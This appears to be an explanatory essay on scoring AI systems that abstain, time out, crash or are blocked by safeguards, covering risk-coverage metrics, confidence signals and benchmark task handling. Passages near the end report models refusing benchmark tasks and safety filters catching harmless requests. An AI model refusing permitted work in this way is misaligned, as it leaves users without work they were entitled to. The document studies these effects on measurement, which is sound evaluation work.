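In practice g is nearly always a threshold on confidence. El-Yaniv and Wiener call this a heuristic. In the noise-free setting they studied, the best way to avoid all errors is to reject any input on which the classifiers that fit the training data disagree. Evaluators of language models have no such set of classifiers, so they rank answers by confidence.

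A risk-coverage curve shows the risk at every coverage. To draw one, an evaluator does the following:

1. Get an answer and a confidence for every item, and grade the answers.
2. Sort the answers from most to least confident.
3. Keep only the first answer and calculate the error rate, then do the same for the first two, the first three and so on.
4. Plot each error rate against the share of items kept.

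The table does this for two invented systems, U and V, which each answered ten items.

| Answers kept | U's latest answer | U's error rate | V's latest answer | V's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0% | wrong | 100% |
| 2 | right | 0% | right | 50% |
| 3 | right | 0% | right | 33% |
| 4 | wrong | 25% | right | 25% |
| 5 | right | 20% | right | 20% |
| 6 | wrong | 33% | right | 17% |
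| 7 | wrong | 43% | right | 14% |
| 8 | wrong | 50% | right | 13% |
| 9 | right | 44% | wrong | 22% |
| 10 | right | 40% | wrong | 30% |

If several answers have the same confidence, their order is arbitrary, which makes the curve arbitrary too. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, solves this by using the error rate expected if the tied answers came in random order.

### Two points on two unknown curves

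A leaderboard normally shows one point for each system. System A has a 30% error rate at 100% coverage, and system B has a 23% error rate at 70% coverage. These two points aren't enough to tell whether both systems lie on the same curve of error rate against coverage or, if not, whose curve is lower.

Only the system with higher coverage has to report its confidence, because the evaluator can lower A's coverage to 70% by dropping its least confident answers. Raising B's coverage to 100% would require the answers B withheld. The right-hand end of B's curve is its counterfactual score, expressed as an error rate.

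Artificial Analysis's published results have the same problem. On AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.2 gives about 91 right or wrong answers per 100 questions, and Gemini 4 Argon gives about 50. To match Argon's error rate at Argon's coverage, Fable 5.2 would have to withhold 41 of its 91 answers, including ten of the 12 wrong ones. Withholding 41 at random would remove about five wrong answers. Using a good confidence signal to choose them might remove ten, but the published figures don't show whether Fable 5.2 has such a signal.

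Even with complete curves, there may be no overall winner, because the curves can cross. U has the lower error rate when each system answers up to three of the ten questions, and V has the lower rate from six upwards. The choice between them depends on how much coverage the user needs.

Curves also cross for real models. Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, gave 20 language models 524 test items. After each answer, Cacioli asked the model whether it would keep or withdraw the answer and whether it would bet on it. Combined, the two replies gave four levels of confidence. The table shows accuracy on all the answers and on the most confident 80% and 50%. The last column is the AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the confidence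 is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

| Model | All answers | Top 80% | Top 50% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.0% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 0.539 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3% | 95.0% | 94.3% | 0.522 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.7% | 96.6% | 97.7% | 0.717 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.4% | 95.7% | 97.0% | 0.646 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.3% | 81.7% | 71.0% | 0.031 |

Gemini 3 Flash is 2.3 points ahead of Sonnet 4.6 if both answer everything, but 3.1 points behind if both answer half. These gaps are small for a test of this size, so the coverage at which the two curves cross is uncertain. Flash's curve is flatter than Sonnet's, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's is also flat. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96.6% of its answers and was right 94% of the time both on those and on the few it withdrew, so withdrawing them did not raise its accuracy.

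DeepSeek-R1's confidence was inversely related to its accuracy. It kept 18% of its answers, of which a quarter were right, and withdrew the rest, of which 98.6% were right, so an evaluator who hadn't drawn the curve would have released its worst answers. The model may have misread the question about keeping or withdrawing answers, since reversing its replies would produce an almost perfect ranking.

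### Reducing a curve to one number

To rank many systems, researchers often average the error rate over the whole curve. With N answers sorted by confidence, and R(k) the error rate on the top k, the area under the risk-coverage curve is

AURC = [R(1) + R(2) + … + R(N)] / N

A lower area is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets the area as the error rate expected if coverage were chosen at random between 0 and 100%. Few users choose coverage that way, so the average may include many settings that nobody would use. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) gives the example of a system that does best at 50% to 70% coverage and has a low area, but does worse than a rival at the 80% coverage a user may need.

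A more serious fault is that AURC weights errors near the top of the ranking very heavily. In the table of ten answers, V has an area of 0.324 and U has 0.256, so U scores better. But V gets more answers right, 70% against 60%. Its confidence ranking is also slightly better, placing a right answer above a wrong one in 67% of the possible pairs, compared with 63% for U. V's most confident answer is wrong, and this one error produces 90% of its area because it counts in the error rate at every coverage and makes that rate 100% at the lowest coverage.

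Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, found such a reversal on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. One system had better accuracy and a better ranking than another but a worse AURC, because it made a few of its 446 errors with high confidence. The pictures that caused such errors were often ambiguous or mislabeled in the data set, so AURC may partly measure labeling mistakes.

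They propose replacing the error rate on the answered items with the generalized risk, which is the share of all items that a system answers wrongly. It equals the ordinary risk multiplied by coverage. For the worked example at 70% coverage, the two measures are:

| | Wrong answers | Risk (share of 70 answered) | Generalized risk (share of 100 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 10 | 14.3% | 10% |
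| System B | 16 | 22.9% | 16% |

At equal coverage, selective risk and generalized risk always rank systems in the same order. At unequal coverages, generalized risk favours the system that answers less. Averaging generalized risk over all coverages gives the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), which gives much less extra weight to errors near the top of the ranking than AURC does. With 100 answers, an error in first place adds about 0.052 to AURC, and an error in 50th place adds 0.007, roughly a seventh as much. The same errors add 0.010 and 0.005 to AUGRC. For the ten-answer systems, V does better, with an AUGRC of 0.115 against 0.170 for U.

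Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of estimating the confidence of image classifiers on six data sets. On five of the six, the top three methods changed when AUGRC replaced AURC. The ranking under each metric was stable across 500 random resamples of the test data, so the changes probably came from the choice of metric, not noise. The experiment doesn't show how often language-model rankings would change.

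AUGRC still treats all errors as equally bad. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems with the same sequence of right and wrong answers have the same AURC, even if one system's errors do far more damage. The proof applies to any metric that depends only on that sequence, including AUGRC. The paper also shows that AURC can rank two systems in the opposite order from their usefulness.

### Knowing the answer and knowing when not to answer

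A system can do well on an area metric because it knows many answers, because it recognizes its mistakes, or both. The formula that Traub and colleagues derive for AUGRC shows how the two abilities combine:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)²

A system that gets 70% of questions right when it answers all of them, and has random confidence, has an AUGRC of 0.15. So does a system that gets about 45% right but always gives its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. The second system could answer the 45% of questions it is most confident about without an error, whereas the first would be wrong 30% of the time at any coverage. But if a user needs every question answered, the second system would get about 55% wrong, compared with 30% for the first.

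Reporting accuracy and AUROC separately avoids this confusion. A has 20 wrong answers among its 30 least confident answers and 10 among the other 70, which gives an AUROC of about 0.76 if confidence carries no further information within either group. Its AUGRC is then 0.095, about halfway between 0.15 for random confidence and 0.045 for a perfect ranking. B's AUGRC can't be calculated because nobody knows how many of its 30 withheld answers were right.

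*To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) describes rescaling AURC in the same way, between a random and a perfect ranking, to make values comparable across models and data sets. Traub and colleagues object that the rescaled AURC still gives too much weight to confident errors. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of rare-disease diagnosis, points out that if two confidence signals rank the same set of answers, AUGRC and AUROC always put the signals in the same order.

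The Brier score also mixes accuracy with the quality of a system's confidence estimates. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, although Opus got 76.0% of the questions right and Gemini 82.7%. The benchmark scored both models on 600 answers but GPT-5 Nano on only 488, so its ranking still compares some systems on different subsets.

Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, tried to measure only how well a model knows when to decline. Each model first took the test with permission to refuse, and then had to answer the questions it had refused. They used the numbers of right and wrong answers among the questions it answered at first and among those it had refused to estimate the Refusal Index, which is the rank correlation between a model's chance of refusing a question and its chance of getting it wrong.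 A value of 1 means the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 means its refusals are unrelated to its errors.

In tests of five models on SimpleQA with four prompts that encouraged different amounts of caution, whole-set accuracy varied across the prompts by 31% of its average, selective accuracy by 19%, and the Refusal Index by only 9%. Among 16 models, accuracy explained about 24% of the variation in the index. The Claude models and most Qwen models judged their own knowledge better than their accuracy would predict, and the Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM-4.5 models judged it worse.

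The index ranks models less consistently than accuracy does. Across eight test settings, its rankings had an agreement score of 0.47, compared with 0.87 for accuracy and 0.25 for random rankings. The index also relies on a statistical model of how refusals and errors are related, and it shares the weaknesses of forced answers.

An evaluator can also check whether a system declines the right questions by giving those questions to another version of it. *Honesty over Accuracy* did this with models trained to abstain. On a set of school mathematics problems, a model trained with a penalty of 1 for each error declined 154. A version trained with no penalty got 34% of those right, compared with 88.5% of the whole set, so the first model tended to decline harder problems. With a penalty of 10, the model declined 878 problems, of which the no-penalty version could solve 75%, so it gave up about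 three right answers for every wrong one it avoided. Some of this increase is unavoidable, because the more questions a model declines, the more they resemble the whole test.

Abstention benchmarks that count only refusals don't measure this drawback. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks models about concepts that don't exist, so a good model should decline. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B declined most often, but were also more likely than others to decline questions about real concepts. In *FinCutBench* (2026), five models answered 1,800 financial questions three times with four options and three times with "I don't know" added. The extra option lowered whole-set accuracy and raised selective accuracy for all five. GPT-6 Astra answered especially few questions, so comparing its selective accuracy directly with the others' would repeat the mistake in the worked example.

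### When a model gives no usable confidence

Comparing systems at equal coverage requires a confidence score for every answer, but many commercial language models provide only text. The simplest substitute is to ask the model how sure it is. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost every answer a confidence of 90 to 100. The average was about 98, but only 81% to 83% of those answers were right. In one condition, it gave five answers a confidence between 60 and 89, and only one was right. Its lower scores were informative, but so rare that a threshold of 90 would barely have reduced coverage.

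Overconfidence alone doesn't prevent a comparison at equal coverage. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* that selective prediction requires a model to rank its answers correctly by confidence, whereas calibration requires its confidence to match its accuracy. A model that says 99% for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one is badly calibrated, but its ranking is perfect for drawing the accuracy–coverage curve. A model that says 70% for every answer, and is right 70% of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to choose which answers to withhold. Calibration matters under a fixed penalty for wrong answers, because the model then has to compare its confidence with a particular threshold.

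Confidence scores also often rank answers poorly. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) tested five models on questions about tables, and only Gemini 2.5 Flash stated confidences that were much better than chance at separating right from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.812. Asking Gemini whether its answer was true, and using the probability it gave to "true", lowered the AUROC to 0.507, though this method helped some of the other models.

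Having a model check its own answers can help on one test and hurt on another. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on school science questions at 80% coverage. The error rate was 36.9% when confidence was based on the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer, and 27.1% with a self-check. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, two other models did worse with the self-check.

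In repeated sampling, the evaluator asks a model the same question several times and treats agreement among the answers as a sign of confidence. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) combined this agreement with six other signals that take little compute, for 100 questions that a model had answered by a vote among four attempts. Of the 50 most confident answers, 47 were correct (94%), compared with 53 of the top 75 (71%) and 62 of all 100. The method needs several runs per question, and the researchers used some graded answers to weight the signals. It also gives high confidence to a wrong answer if the model makes the same mistake every time.

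A third substitute is to vary the instructions so that the model answers more or fewer questions, and to plot one point for each version. The steady Refusal Index across four prompts suggests that this can work, since the prompts seem to have moved each model along much the same curve. But the model has to respond to the instructions. Moon told 12 open models to abstain unless their chance of being right was above a stated threshold. When the prompt offered "I abstain" as a reply, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the average abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without that line, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 percentage points, when it should have raised it.

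Even when Moon supplied these models with a candidate answer and its probability of being correct, the threshold made almost no difference to whether they gave that answer, so their problem wasn't only misjudging their own chances. Larger models may do better. Moon notes that the four leading models in a case study by Kalai's group abstained more as the threshold rose, though at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four still scored worse than a model that never answers.

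An evaluator can instead apply the threshold outside the model, by collecting a confidence for each answer and withholding answers whose confidence falls below the threshold. Raising the threshold can then never increase coverage. But a threshold may not transfer between tests. Moon used one set of trivia questions to convert the models' confidences into probabilities, then applied the same conversion to another set. At a 75% threshold, this method did worse than giving the models "I abstain" as an option.

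Training can improve the confidence signal. Luo and colleagues rewarded models for giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, which produced better risk-coverage curves than training for accuracy or calibration did. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes a separate selector trained to decide which of Qwen3-14B's answers to show, with the model itself left unchanged. On the trivia test TriviaQA, the selector showed more answers than the original filter, with a lower error rate, but the results didn't show reliable abstention on other data sets.

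A risk-coverage curve therefore describes a model together with its source of confidence. If A uses repeated sampling to decide which answers to withhold and B relies on its own refusals, A's nine-point lead at 70% coverage may come partly from the sampling. Using the same method for both would remove that advantage, but may favour whichever model the method suits better, as the yes-or-no check on Gemini's answers shows. A customer choosing between finished products should compare them using the confidence signal each one comes with.

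## Time-outs, errors, blocked requests and dropped tasks

Scoring rules and confidence thresholds suit questions that a system chose to leave blank. Before scoring any other blank, an evaluator has to work out whether the system, the test equipment or the evaluator caused it.

It is fair to give a system a zero if it writes a program too slow to finish. If the network went down, the evaluator should run the task again, because a zero would reflect the network failure rather than the system's ability. If evaluators drop a task for one system, the comparison is sound only if they drop it for the others too. Many failures are harder to attribute to either the system or the evaluation, because limits on time and memory affect systems differently depending on how they work.

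### Crashes and memory limits

In an agent benchmark, a model works on a computer through many steps, writing and running programs. Each attempt runs in a container, a sealed-off part of a larger machine with its own allowance of memory and processing power. Anthropic's engineers found that up to 6% of their attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an agent solves by typing commands, were failing because of container errors. Most of these errors were unrelated to the model's ability to solve the task.

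Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* traces the problem to how the company enforced the benchmark's recommended allowances. Its system killed any container that exceeded the recommended amount, even briefly, while the official leaderboard used a provider that tolerated short peaks. The engineers then ran the same model on the same tasks under six settings, from strict to unlimited, three of which are shown in the table.

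| Memory and processor limit | Attempts lost to equipment errors | Success rate, compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | no significant change (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Tripling the allowance removed almost two-thirds of the errors but barely changed the success rate, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Counting those crashes as wrong answers therefore did little harm. Removing the limit altogether cut errors by another 1.6 points but raised the success rate by almost 4. Even if every attempt that no longer crashed had succeeded, that would explain less than half of the rise. The rest came from agents that could now install large software packages or run memory-intensive tests.

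Looser limits therefore recover missing answers up to a point, and beyond it they make the test easier. The cause of a crash can be hard to assign, as in one task that involves fitting a statistical model. Some AI models begin by installing a large set of data-science tools, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory before they write any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and finish. The evaluator set the limit, but a solution within it existed, so a zero is defensible if the limit is public and the same for everyone.

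The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where agents repair real software. Giving them five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points over 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both a guaranteed allowance and a higher ceiling, close enough together that scores at the two don't differ by more than noise. It advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points until evaluators document and match these settings.

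Rerunning crashed attempts can inflate a system's score. Suppose an agent solves a task on half of its attempts, and on the rest its program uses up all the memory and crashes. An evaluator who treats every crash as an equipment fault and reruns it once will record a success 75% of the time. The rule for reruns has to cover only errors that the evaluator can trace to the equipment, and apply to every system.

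### Time-outs as censored results

Unlike an ordinary blank, a time-out carries some information. If an evaluator stops an agent after an hour, we know that it needed more than an hour, but not how much more or whether it would ever have finished. Statisticians call such a measurement censored, a term common in medical research, where a study may end while some patients are still alive.

Leaving censored results out of an average favours systems that give up or get stuck on hard tasks. Competitions between solvers, programs that search for solutions to logical puzzles, deal with this through the penalized average runtime:

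penalized average = (total time on solved problems + k × time limit × number of time-outs) / number of problems

Each time-out counts as k times the time limit. The SAT Competition, a contest between solvers, has used a limit of 5,000 seconds and k = 2, and research on choosing between solvers often uses k = 10. With the competition's settings, a solver that finishes nine of ten problems in 100 seconds each and times out on the tenth averages 1,090 seconds, slightly worse than a solver that finishes all ten in 1,000 seconds each.

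| Average time in seconds | Fast solver (9 of 10) | Steady solver (10 of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Solved problems only | 100 | 1,000 |
| k = 1 | 590 | 1,000 |
| k = 2 | 1,090 | 1,000 |
| k = 10 | 5,090 | 1,000 |

Setting k = 1 treats the tenth problem as if the fast solver had finished it exactly at the limit. This gives the lowest average consistent with the data, and there is no highest one because the solver might never have finished. The steady solver wins when k is above about 1.8, so the choice of k can decide the winner, as the choice of penalty for a wrong answer can.

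Plotting the share of problems solved against the time allowed avoids the choice. The fast solver solves 90% at any limit of 100 seconds or more, and the steady solver solves nothing until 1,000 seconds and then everything. Readers can see which is better at any given limit. The evaluator needs only one set of runs, at the longest limit, because the recorded finishing times show what each system would have solved under every shorter one. This works for solvers, which run the same way whatever the limit. An agent told it has eight hours may work differently from one told it has one hour, so a curve built from eight-hour runs is less reliable at short limits. The horizontal axis can also show money instead of time, which may be more useful to a customer who pays per task.

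A time limit also makes a model's score depend on the speed of the servers that run it. Anthropic's engineers noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, though they did not measure the effect. The servers probably respond more slowly when traffic is heavy. A limit on tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, doesn't depend on the servers. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes SWE-bench runs limited to 2 million tokens of new text and 20 million of re-read text. A model that exceeds the limit has to submit its work as it stands, so the run gives an ordinary result instead of a censored one. Epoch AI has seen models reach the limit only in odd cases, such as getting stuck in a loop.

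Terminal-Bench has moved towards longer limits. Version 2.1 repaired 28 of the 89 tasks, some of which had budgets too tight for a valid solution to finish, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team gave every task eight hours, after test runs with ample headroom. They report that leading models now rarely or never time out. They published neither a time-out rate nor the same models' scores under the old limits, so the size of the effect on the ranking is unknown.

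The exception was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, which sometimes ran out of time or exceeded its maximum output. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. Part of the cause is that the model is wordy, and part may be that the evaluators had not switched on a setting that allows longer outputs.

Snorkel AI, a data company that helps to build such benchmarks, found that most of Claude Fable 5.1's time-outs came after it had tried to write large files through the terminal, lost its place and failed to recover, often with the work close to right. The model caused these failures itself, so a zero describes what a user would have received. But the time-outs don't show that it was unable to solve the tasks, and a longer limit might not have helped, because it was stuck rather than just slow. On the tasks common to both runs, Claude Opus's success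 rate on single attempts was 6.2 points higher.

### Questions that students never reach

School tests have the same problem on a much larger scale. Robitzsch (2021) describes missing answers as prevalent in studies such as PISA, in which the OECD compares 15-year-olds across dozens of countries. Test designers call a question "omitted" if the student skipped it but answered a later one, and "unreached" if it comes after the last question the student answered, usually because time ran out.

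Suppose a test has 40 questions. A typical student in country J answers all of them and gets 24 right. A typical student in country K works more slowly, reaches only the first 30, skips three of those and gets 20 of the other 27 right.

| Treatment of blanks | Country J | Country K |
|---|---|---|
| All blanks wrong | 60% | 50% |
| Omitted wrong, unreached ignored | 60% | 67% |
| All blanks ignored | 60% | 74% |

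K is 10 points behind or up to 14 points ahead, depending only on the rule. PISA changed its rule for unreached questions. Through 2012 it counted them as wrong when it scored students, and from 2015 it treated them as if the student had never received them, though it still counted omitted questions as wrong.

In a 2021 *Science* article on country rankings, Steffi Pohl, Esther Ulitzsch and Matthias von Davier argue for separating the factors behind a good score, which include how students approach the test as well as what they know. According to Freie Universität Berlin's summary of the article, the order of countries can change with the weight given to each part of students' test-taking behaviour.

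Counting unreached questions as wrong makes a test partly a measure of speed. But if they don't count, students can raise their scores by spending all their time on the early questions, and a country could teach them to do this. A benchmark that ignored agents' time-outs would give developers the same incentive, because their models could spend unlimited time on the easiest tasks and let the rest expire. This is a good reason to count time-outs as failures, even when a longer limit might have turned some of them into successes.

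### Tasks that only some evaluators drop

For about two years, most developers of leading models reported a score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, but some ran fewer than 500. Some problems need network access to run their tests, or software versions that conflict with one another, so even a correct solution may fail on a particular company's machines.

| Evaluator | Tasks run | Tasks dropped | Most that the dropped tasks could add to or take from the score |
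|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 484 | 16 | 3.2 points |
| OpenAI, for GPT-5 | 477 | 23 | 4.6 points |
| Anthropic, for Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 489 | 11 | 2.2 points |
| Anthropic, for later models | 500 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the share of the 500 tasks that the evaluator didn't run, which is also the width of the range that the full score could fall in.

At GPT-5's launch in August 2025, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) that the model had solved 74.9% of the tasks, or about 357 of 477. Its score on the full set of 500 would have been 71.4% if it had failed all 23 tasks that OpenAI left out, and 76.0% if it had solved them all. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, put GPT-5 ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which was released the same week and which the article reported at 74.5%. That score is well inside GPT-5's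 range. To stay ahead on all 500 tasks, GPT-5 would have had to solve at least 16 of the 23 omitted tasks, and at its usual rate it would have solved about 17.

The dropped tasks are probably not very different from the rest. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 Mini scored 59.9% on the official leaderboard with the 16 tasks that Epoch leaves out, and 59.8% without them. At least one model had solved 11 of the 16. But Epoch's list differs from OpenAI's, and even a small difference could erase a lead of 0.4 points.

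It is also smaller than the noise in a single run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified by three models and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The companies also used their own prompts and software. OpenAI, for instance, gave GPT-5 a short prompt that stressed checking the solution. The benchmark's own leaderboard reduces such differences by running every language model with the same simple agent on all 500 tasks, according to SWE-bench.

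GPT-5's lead over OpenAI's earlier model o3 is much safer. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5*, all of the company's runs use the same fixed subset of 477 tasks, so the two scores, 74.9% and 69.1%, cover the same tasks. GPT-5 solved about 28 more of them than o3. Even if o3 had solved all 23 missing tasks and GPT-5 none, GPT-5 would still have led by about five tasks, or 1 point, on the full set.

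OpenAI also published the names of the 23 tasks, so a competitor with results for each task could have recalculated its score on the same 477, removing the uncertainty. With just the number of dropped tasks, the competitor could have calculated only a range for that score.

Dropping a flawed task for every system is different, and SWE-bench Verified was created this way. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark, with three developers checking each task for vague instructions and for tests that would reject a valid solution. A task was dropped if any of the three flagged a serious problem, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI and the benchmark's creators chose the final 500 from the rest.

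GPT-4o's best score with open-source agent software then doubled, from 16% to 33.2%. To check whether the screening had simply kept the easy tasks, OpenAI grouped tasks by how long a developer would need for them. If the new set merely had more easy tasks, the success rate within each group would have stayed the same, but it rose, most clearly in the two easiest groups, which contain the most tasks. That fits the removal of impossible tasks from every group. Screening of this kind could not fix the problem that later led OpenAI to stop using the benchmark. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports evidence that leading models saw some of the problems and solutions during training.

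Removing a task for every system keeps the comparison on the same tasks, but it can still favour some systems. The Terminal-Bench team removed eight tasks from version 4.0. Two had become too easy, as the latest models all solved them in five out of five attempts. Two had public solutions, two had unresolved faults, and two led models to refuse. Removing the last two helps models that refused them and takes points from models that solved them.

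The team numbers its versions by what must be redone, to prevent comparisons between different sets of tasks. A change in the first number, such as from 3.0 to 4.0, means everyone must rerun their models. A change in the second means regrading the old attempts, and a change in the third leaves the scores valid.

### Requests that a safeguard blocks

Smaller AI systems screen requests to Anthropic's Claude Fable models for dangerous uses of biology, cybersecurity and some other subjects, and divert the requests they flag to a weaker model. Anthropic tuned these filters cautiously, and its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledges that they sometimes catch harmless requests, though they act in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Benchmarks can trigger the filters far more often because they contain many more questions on science and computer security than ordinary conversations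 do.

An evaluator can count a blocked item as wrong, score a substitute model's answer, or exclude the item. Vals AI published the first two scores for Claude Fable 5.1, and readers can calculate the third from its figures. Substitutes helped with 23 of 267 attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 195 of 262 on SRE Bench.

| | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SRE Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked items wrong | 79.0% | 10.7% |
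| Substitute's answers scored | 85.0% | 22.9% |
| Blocked items excluded | 86.5% | 41.8% |
| Success rate on the blocked items, with a substitute | 70% | 16% |

How the evaluator treats blocked items changes the score by 7.5 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and by 31 points on SRE Bench. We can learn little about Fable 5.1 itself from any of the three SRE Bench figures, because the first two depend mainly on how the evaluator treats the 195 blocked items, and the third covers only the 67 items that the filters let through, which may be unlike the rest. The choice also affected a test of legal research, far from biology and security, where counting substitute-assisted items as failures lowered the score from 55.29% to 54.33%.

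Scoring the substitute's answer measures what a customer gets with the default settings. Artificial Analysis (2026) did this when it tested Claude Fable 5 in June, and recorded substitutes in about 8% of tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5 scored 53% with Opus 4.8 answering 9% of the questions, while Opus 4.8 on its own scored just under 46%. If those 9% had counted as wrong, Fable 5's score would have been between 44% and 53%. If Opus 4.8 did about as well on them as on the whole test, they contributed around 4 points, so Fable 5 would still have led with about 49% after counting them as wrong.

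Excluding blocked tasks is fair only if they are excluded for every system. Agents' Last Exam reported a score calculated this way and another that included every task. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. GPT-5.5's pass rate was almost the same with and without the excluded tasks, which suggests that the exclusion did not distort the comparison. On the tasks that went to the substitute, Fable 5's pass rate was 17.6%.

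Evaluators first have to identify which answers came from the substitute. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so a tester who didn't search the logs would have credited the weaker model's work to Fable 5.

Anthropic can run the model with fewer filters, which outside testers usually can't do. Claude Mythos is the same underlying model as Fable, with the safeguards lifted in some areas, and Anthropic offers it only to selected organisations. The difference between their scores is an estimate of how much the filters lower Fable's score. The June scores in the table come from R&D World (2026), and the September scores come from *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the blogger paddo (2026).

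| Benchmark | Mythos | Fable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (June, version 5) | 95.5% | 95.0% | 0.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro (June, version 5) | 80.3% | 80.0% | 0.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (June, version 5) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 3.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (September, version 5.1) | 60.9% | 55.8% | 5.1 |

The filters made almost no difference to ordinary software repair, but on Terminal-Bench 2.1 they cut the lead over GPT-5.5, which scored 83.4%, from 4.6 points to 0.9. Anthropic attributes the whole September gap to tasks on which the security filters intervened, but some of it could be chance. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so if the two runs were independent, the gap is a little less than two standard errors.

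For some other tests in September, Anthropic chose the harshest treatment. Paddo reports from the company's documentation that Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 a zero on every OSWorld and AutomationBench task where the safeguards intervened. These scores are lower bounds on what the models could do without filters, and a customer who has the substitute switched on would also get better results than they suggest.

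A model can be blocked partway through a task. *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong*, from the biology-software company LatchBio, reports that on most of the company's benchmarks the majority of Fable 5.1's refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. By then the typical run had produced about 1,900 tokens and four commands, and 40% of these runs had opened a file of biological data. The same item may therefore be blocked on one attempt and not on the next, depending on the steps the model takes. If a substitute model takes over partway, both models have contributed to the answer and the evaluator can't assign it to either. LatchBio recommends switching the substitute on so that the work already done isn't lost.

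The filters and the substitutes also change. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* names Opus 5 as the model that receives blocked biology requests, which went to Opus 4.8 at the June launch. By September, when Fable 5.1 came out, Anthropic was describing the security filters behind its Terminal-Bench 4.0 result as an earlier, less precise version. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that substitutes wrote about 4% of Fable 5.1's output tokens across its index, but its June figure of 8% was a share of tasks, so the two figures don't show whether the filters had become less strict. The arrangement continues in Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes as the same underlying model as its Mythos counterpart. A score for any of these models therefore applies only to the filters and substitute in use on the test date,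 and a tester who reruns the benchmark a few months later may be measuring a different combination under the same name.
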